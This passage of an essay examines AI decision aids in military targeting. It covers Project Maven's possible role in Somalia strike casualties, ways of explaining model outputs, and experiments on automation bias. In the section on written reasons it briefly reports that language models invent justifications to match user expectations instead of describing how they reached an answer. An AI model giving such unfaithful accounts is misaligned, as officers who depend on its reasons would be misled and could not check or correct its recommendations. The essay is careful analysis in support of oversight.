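Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the old record and the unconnected note are better supported than Maven's role, because satellite images and several news investigations are consistent with them. The most useful missing evidence would be the log of what the system displayed about the site and who opened which records. Investigators used the Aegis tapes in a similar way to establish what the Vincennes crew could have seen.

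### Somalia before and after Maven

Investigations of single strikes can't show whether a decision aid makes a whole campaign more or less dangerous for civilians. Airwars' records allow a rough comparison for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which Shabibi published in The Intercept.

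| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from carrying out more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are due to more strikes and about 19 to a higher toll per strike. The evidence for a higher toll per strike is weaker because the counts are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so chance could produce a difference of that size.

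The increase in strikes and deaths in Somalia may have had causes other than Maven finding more targets. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed the "near certainty" standard that strikes there had previously had to meet, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Private contractors also took on a larger role.

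These changes would probably have raised both figures even without Maven, because easier approval leads to more strikes, and accepting more doubt about who is present leads to more civilian deaths per strike. The rules and the software changed at nearly the same time, so comparing the two periods cannot separate their effects. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review of 884 air operations, also based on Airwars data, that linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes. This link makes the rule changes a plausible explanation, though it too is only a correlation.

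Operators in Somalia soon stopped using Maven's early algorithms, according to Manson, which is another reason to doubt that Maven caused the increase in strikes. They may have started using the software again later in the two-year period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and Shabibi thinks it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

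The casualty counts are also disputed. Al Jazeera, citing the Guardian, reports that US Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths from its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170. If the military's figure is right, there are almost no deaths to compare. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, so better reporting after 2017 could also have made its toll appear to rise.

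A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. Failing that, researchers could check whether strikes and deaths rose after the rules were loosened but before Maven arrived. If they did, the looser rules would be the more likely cause. The existing figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but they don't show that it made them more dangerous either.

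## Can an operator tell why the system flagged a target?

An operator can follow a short decision tree from the first question to the label. Nobody can follow a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers this way, so engineers add software that gives a simplified explanation of what influenced the output. Even an operator who knows exactly why the system flagged a man may still not know whether the man is a fighter, because the model may have been trained on incorrect records.

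### A tree's path

At the checkpoint, the full explanation for a "hostile" label might be "one occupant, did not comply". A soldier can check both answers by looking at the car again. But the explanation doesn't show whether the rule is a good one, and the Afghan incident reports include 74 harmless drivers whom the tree would have labelled "hostile" for the same two reasons.

A tree learned from data can be just as readable even when the labels in that data are wrong. If the records list civil defence workers as "operatives", as Lavender's training data reportedly did, the tree might test whether a man reaches bombed sites within an hour and calls the same control room on every shift. A civil defence worker could meet both conditions, and an operator reading the path through the tree would not see that the label was wrong.

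Still, an officer who knows how rescue services work might read the two questions and recognise an ambulance driver. He could not do that from a score of 0.75 alone.

### The weight of each piece of evidence

A Bayesian network can show its prior, its tables and how far each piece of evidence moved the result. One convenient measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms add up. For the silent aircraft outside its corridor, with the invented figures we used earlier, the sum looks like this:

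| | Odds or likelihood ratio | Weight (base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 19 | −1.28 |
| Silence | 9.5 | +0.98 |
| Outside the corridor | 6 | +0.78 |
| Result | 3 to 1 | +0.48 |

The officer can see that the aircraft's silence counted for a little more than its course. He can also check how different evidence would change the answer. If the aircraft were still silent but inside its corridor, the probability that it was hostile would be 18% instead of 75%, so an officer who doubts the reported position knows how much the result depends on it.

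The weights become ambiguous when pieces of evidence depend on each other. In the version where one electrical fault often causes both the silence and the course, the course adds 0.08 if the network counts the silence first, but 0.78 if it counts the course first. Together, the two facts add 1.06 in either order. Both figures for the course are correct, so a display that shows only one could mislead the operator.

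Designers could also attach a source and a date to every number in the tables, so that the officer can see whether it came from records or an expert's guess. This is easier than with a learned model, because somebody entered each number.

### What a forest's importances leave out

The usual summary of a random forest is a list of feature importances. One way to calculate a feature's importance is to shuffle its values, such as the number of masts each phone connected to, among the phones in the test data and measure how much accuracy falls. A large fall means that the forest relies on that feature.

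The list describes how the forest behaves across everyone, not why it flagged one person. It doesn't show whether a high value raises or lowers the score. It can also understate a feature's importance. If a phone's home town and its most-used mast carry nearly the same information, the forest can still use one when the software shuffles the other. Both will then look unimportant, even if the forest depends heavily on where people live.

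To help explain why it flagged a person, the software can change one feature of his record at a time and recalculate his score. Suppose a man scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.60, and his score drops to 0.35 when one contact is removed. The operator learns that the flag depends on that contact and can look up who it is. If the contact is the man's brother, the calculation won't show that. The result can also be meaningless if the altered record is unrealistic, such as one showing a phone that went on ten overnight trips but connected to only one mast.

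An explanation can be correct even when the accusation is wrong. An explanation of why the Al Jazeera bureau chief ranked so high on the NSA's list would presumably have cited trips he really had made.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a person could understand each part but there are too many parts to get through. A forest of decision trees is opaque in this sense, since anyone can read one tree but nobody has time to read 500. A system is opaque in principle if no one, including its developers, can understand it. Wood and Rebera consider neural networks opaque in both senses.

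### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a detector's score. Software can make one by covering each small patch in turn and recording how far the score falls. If the colour lies on the sand around a tank rather than on the tank, the detector is relying on the background, and engineers can add training images with other kinds of ground.

Heat maps are less useful to operators, because they show which pixels affected the score but not whether the label is right. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a system produced two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute, yet the maps were remarkably similar. Likewise, a heat map centred on a lorry could accompany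 the label "missile launcher" or "farm vehicle".

An object that the detector misses normally has no heat map, and people are bad at noticing such omissions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites five experiments on finding objects in images, in which participants had more difficulty with targets that the AI had missed than with its false alarms.

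### Written reasons

A language model can explain a recommendation in fluent sentences, which makes its explanation the easiest to read and perhaps the hardest to judge. The model generates both the recommendation and the reason for it as text. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns, based on a 2023 study by Turpin and others, that language models make up justifications to match what the user expects instead of describing the process that produced the answer. Models have changed a lot since 2023, so the problem may be more or less common now, but a reader still cannot tell an invented reason from a faithful one by its style.

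Developers can test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by changing something that should not matter. Suppose they give a model 100 lists of possible targets, then give it the same lists with the order of the targets reversed. If the top recommendation changes in 30 cases and the written reasons never mention the order, those reasons have left out something that affected the answer. The test can catch only influences that someone thinks to vary, so passing it does not prove that the reasons are complete.

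An unfaithful reason can still contain true and useful claims about the target. If the text cites a satellite image from Tuesday showing launchers in a yard, an officer can open the image and look. The engineer cares whether the launchers caused the model to rank the yard first, but the officer mainly needs to know whether they are there. The danger is greater when the text contains only general statements that nobody can check, such as "consistent with command activity". Military Times reported that Claude, within Maven, drafts legal justifications for strikes. Such a draft may be a good argument for a strike, but it is not evidence that any person or software weighed the civilian harm before choosing the strike.

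### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. The studies they reviewed had 19,774 participants in total, and medicine was the most common subject. These are some of the experiments that bear on explanations:

| Participants and task | What they received | Reported result |
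|---|---|---|
| 92 radiologists reading mammograms | Heat maps and scores | Better accuracy when the AI was right, more overdiagnosis when it was wrong |
| 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions | Four formats of explanation | No significant improvement in spotting wrong recommendations |
| 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants | Explanations with more or less detail | Very simple explanations misled most when the AI was wrong |
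| 1,403 people in a staff-selection task | Explanations of AI recommendations | Complex explanations added to mental load |
| 160 students managing uncrewed vehicles | A transparent recommender, with feedback meant to calibrate trust | The feedback did not help |
| 731 people solving mazes | Explanations that varied in difficulty | Less overreliance under some conditions, chiefly hard tasks with easy explanations |

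The radiologists' result calls for some caution, because Romeo and Conti also report no significant overall difference between the groups in that study. They suggest the doctors used the coloured areas as a shortcut and neglected the rest of the image.

The maze study is the main exception, and it makes a persuasive case that people check advice when checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves. An explanation of a route through a maze is easy to check, because anyone can trace the line and see if it hits a wall. A heat map on a grainy image of a lorry offers no such clear test. If this is right, explanations will help officers mainly when they point to something an officer can quickly check.

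Explanations can raise average accuracy while making people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a negotiation game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time and often improved accuracy, but they did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

That combination could be harmful in targeting. Suppose an aid recommends 100 attacks, 90 of them on real targets. Without explanations, officers accept 80% of those 90 and 40% of the other 10. With explanations, they accept 90% of the 90 and 70% of the 10.

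| | Correct decisions | Wrong attacks | Missed threats | Total loss (9 per wrong attack, 1 per missed threat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 78 | 4 | 18 | 54 |
| With explanations | 84 | 7 | 9 | 72 |

The officers make fewer mistakes overall, but the total loss rises by a third. The explanations would look successful if only accuracy were measured.

Few of these experiments resemble targeting. Romeo and Conti list only five or six on defence and security, and most of those were not designed to compare advice with and without explanations. In one, 30 people ran a simulated drone mission with alerts, basic explanations and automatic rerouting. Romeo and Conti cite it for the idea that people may rely on a machine to save mental effort, even when they don't overtrust it.

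The study closest to a decision to fire is an Australian one, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, but it tested labels without explanations. Participants were asked whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people felt sure of what they saw. Operators who can see a target for themselves may have little use for a label or an explanation of it. We can infer little from this about how operators would treat a list of phone numbers, which they can't check by looking.

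Facts about the subject may help more than facts about the model. In another study in the review, 40 students assessed loan applications, and those given background knowledge about lending relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. For an officer, the equivalent might be a map of schools and ambulance stations instead of a chart of feature importances. In a hiring experiment in the review, warning people that the AI could be wrong led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly.

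### Readable models or tested ones?

Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from examples like the husky, arguing that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation simpler than the model must misdescribe it somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the model. If a short tree matches a forest's answers for 95% of people, it gives a wrong account of the other 5%. Even where the two agree, the forest may have used different features.

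The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a less absolute position in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which asks that users be able to understand and challenge an aid's output. It describes rule-based aids as more predictable because they always produce the same output for the same input. This slightly overstates the contrast, since a trained forest also gives the same score for the same record until someone retrains it. The more important difference is that people wrote the rules for a rule-based aid and can say what they meant by them. The ICRC accepts that written rules are less useful for complex assessments with unknown variables.

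Wood disagrees, arguing that a soldier needs to know when a system works and when it fails, which training can teach without explaining its inner workings. Explanations mainly help engineers design a system or repair it after a mistake. In combat, a short explanation may omit the factor that caused the error, while a complete one may take too long to read and require a computer scientist's training. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and might then assign people to systems they barely know, assuming that anyone can read the explanations. He would rather have operators train with one system for a long time, as a dog handler does with a dog.

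The comparison with a dog handler is limited because the handler finds out when the dog is wrong. If 5% of an aid's flags are wrong and an officer learns the truth about 20 of them, there is a 36% chance that he will have seen no mistakes. In war he may learn the truth about far fewer, because nobody investigates most of the deaths. Exercises with known targets can provide the missing feedback, but only for the conditions of the exercise.

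Wood and Rebera argue that a commander should deploy an opaque system only if he expects to run out of capacity for sound decisions without it and has no better option, such as a subordinate or a simpler program. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. If a commander who handed tasks to an opaque system has more than a little judgement left at the end of the day, he delegated too early.

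This would prevent casual use, but it brings in the opaque system when its supervisor is close to exhaustion and least able to notice its mistakes. It also depends on tired people judging accurately how tired they are. Wood and Rebera expect superiors to take the decision away from subordinates who lack the necessary judgement, and they present their approach as an addition to technical safeguards.

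Much of the dispute depends on how much less accurate a readable model is. In the earlier example, a road carries 10 hostile vehicles and 990 harmless ones. If a readable model and an opaque one find equally many hostile vehicles, but the readable model wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones and the opaque model 1%, the readable model raises about 20 false alarms and the opaque one about 10. If officers catch none of the opaque model's false alarms, the readable model is safer only if its reasons help them catch more than half of its own. The experiments above don't show whether officers would catch that many, because most of the experiments tested explanations added to an AI's advice rather than fully readable models.

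The case for readable models is probably strongest for systems that score people, because an officer who cannot follow the reasoning has almost no other way to find a mistake. With images, the analyst can check the picture itself, which he cannot do with a phone record. Insisting on a readable model for images could also mean doing without a detector, because no known short list of questions about pixels reliably identifies a tank.

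### Hidden sources and short reviews

Even a fully readable model may give its user an incomplete explanation, because armed forces restrict access to intelligence sources. An officer without clearance for a particular informant might see only "restricted source, weight +0.8". Suppose that line appears twice for a man whose prior probability of being a fighter is 1%, raising it to about 29%. If both reports came from the same informant and the second adds nothing new, the probability should be about 6%, but the officer has no way of knowing that the reports share a source. A neutral code for each source would reveal the repetition without identifying the informant.

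People outside the armed forces see even less. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box", an opaque system inside a secretive institution, neither of which outsiders can verify. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, argues that events in Ukraine and Gaza are testing promises that commanders will understand their AI systems. Forces use off-the-shelf products, and there are no clear guidelines on how much a commander must understand.

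A good explanation can be useless if the operator has too little time to read and check it. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets could have read about 80 words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, with no time left to open a source. The ICRC wants armed forces to preserve time for deliberation and points out that they already recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

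Merging everything into one number can save reading time, but it removes the parts that an officer might question. The ICRC warns that an aid which combines several analyses may leave the user to decide only whether to trust it. In the hiring experiment, which had 93 participants, people spent less effort checking when the screen showed one overall matching score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were no worse, so the harm is a risk but has not been established.

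### Before the strike and after it

Operators and investigators need different displays. An operator has to decide whether to attack this target now, while an investigator usually has months to reconstruct what happened.

| | Operator before a strike | Investigator afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The few items that mattered most, their age, and whether they share a source | Every input as it stood at the time |
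| Model | How often it is right in similar conditions | The exact version, settings and threshold, ready to run again |
| Uncertainty | What new fact would change the recommendation | The score, and any warnings the software gave or suppressed |
| People | Time to check and authority to refuse | Who saw what, for how long, and what they decided |

Knowing how old a record is may help an operator more than any explanation of the model. At Minab, a date beside the label "military facility" would have been more useful than a perfect explanation of how Maven ranked the site.

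Wording can also help operators understand a system's output. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of presenting a forecast. One display gives a 90% chance of an uprising, while the other shows that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the cases where three named indicators were present. With the second, a commander can see what the number is based on and ask how many such cases there were and whether the present one resembles them. If someone had recorded the results, a targeting aid could likewise report, for example, that analysts had confirmed 30 of the last 50 detections in snow.

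The investigator needs the original model and data, because an explanation saved at the time could be misleading. With them, he can change one input and run the case again. If a target stays at the top of the list after he corrects its record from "barracks" to "school", the record was not the only problem. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain systems within weeks or months, and that some systems could rewrite their own programs during operation. An army that keeps only the latest version may therefore be unable to reproduce a strike recommendation made months earlier.

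Probasco and colleagues recommend that units routinely log how they use decision aids and how well the aids perform. They also want an AI safety officer in each unit to document harmful incidents, and armed forces to publish at least some of the reports so that others can avoid the same mistakes. The logs should include the recommendations that officers rejected. Otherwise investigators could study the errors that officers missed, but could not tell how many others they had caught or what they had noticed.
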